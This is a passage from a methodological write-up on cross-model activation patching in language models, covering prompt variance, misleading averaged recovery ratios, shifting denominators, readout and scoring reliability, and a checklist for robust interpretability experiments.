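A patching result can also depend on the prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that a circuit can change when researchers resample or rephrase the prompts, and that different templates tend to activate different circuits. A study should therefore rank heads on several samples and wordings, and check which heads keep appearing. The chat template that made base models seem immune to wrong hints is an extreme case of this.

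Even with the right heads and prompts, averaging a separate recovery ratio for each text, as Sun and colleagues do, can mislead when some of the gaps are small. Suppose a patch gives these invented results on three texts:

| Text | Gap between models | Change after patch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 5.0 |

Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 0.51, whereas the average ratio is 2.0, which would suggest that the patch far overshot the donor. The third text, where the models barely differ, accounts for almost all of the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues find that extreme scores on single examples often come from how researchers define the metric rather than from a fault in the circuit. Researchers can set a minimum gap, as Haseeb and Tahir did, and report the three underlying values next to the ratio, as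 Gupta and Gupta did.

A patching result can also mislead when the patch changes the measure's denominator. Gupta and Gupta's main measure excludes answers that match neither the prompt nor the model's memory. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, following the prompt on 60, its memory on 20 and neither on 20. After a patch, the counts are 36, 12 and 52. The share following the prompt is 0.75 both times, although the model now follows it on 24 fewer questions.

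In Gupta and Gupta's data, correcting this problem changed one estimated effect from −0.040 to −0.162. Their remedy is to fix the set of questions before the intervention, count every question in it, and report separately how often the model chose neither answer. The caving rate can have the same problem, because its denominator is the number of questions the model gets right without a hint. If a patch makes the model fail the questions it had answered with least confidence, the caving rate could fall even though the model is no better at resisting hints.

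A readout may also be less accurate for one model than for the other. Gupta and colleagues read answers from the probabilities of the option letters. For the instruct models and the 7- to 13-billion-parameter training checkpoints they checked, this matched the answer the model wrote on 94% to 100% of prompts. It matched less often for base models in plain text, so a difference between a base model and its aligned version could partly reflect this mismatch.

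An intervention can also make automatic scoring less reliable. Gupta and Gupta's program looks for the expected answer in the model's text. It agreed with a language-model judge on about 73% of outputs from models without an intervention, but on only 58% of outputs from steered models, which often mentioned an answer without committing to it. One of the researchers labelled 20 of the steered outputs without seeing either verdict. The judge matched 95% of these labels and the program 75%. The sample is tiny and deliberately included many disputed cases, but it suggests that checking a metric only on unpatched models is not enough.

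### A checklist for cross-model patching

- Choose the heads on one set of prompts and report results on another. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 new ones to test it.
- Compare the chosen heads with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) draws three such sets from outside the heads under study, but more are better. In one of Gupta and Gupta's tests, removing a group of late-layer components lowered a signal by 0.174, which might look meaningful next to a single random set. Across 100 random sets, however, the average was 0.141 with a standard deviation of 0.108. The eight prompt-following heads scored 0.638, higher than all 100.
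- Check what the random sets contain, since two of the Tulu controls failed because they included the layer with the main writer head.
- Patch in both directions, with the heads both one at a time and together.
- Patch the same heads on an unrelated control task in the same format.
- Let the patched model write full answers and have a judge rate them without knowing which condition produced them, because a multiple-choice score can collapse while most written answers stay safe.
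- Test a full fine-tune as well as a LoRA model, and measure the drift between each one's activations and the base model's. If a patch works for LoRA but fails after full fine-tuning, the drift helps to show whether the behaviour moved to other heads or the two models stopped using the same directions.
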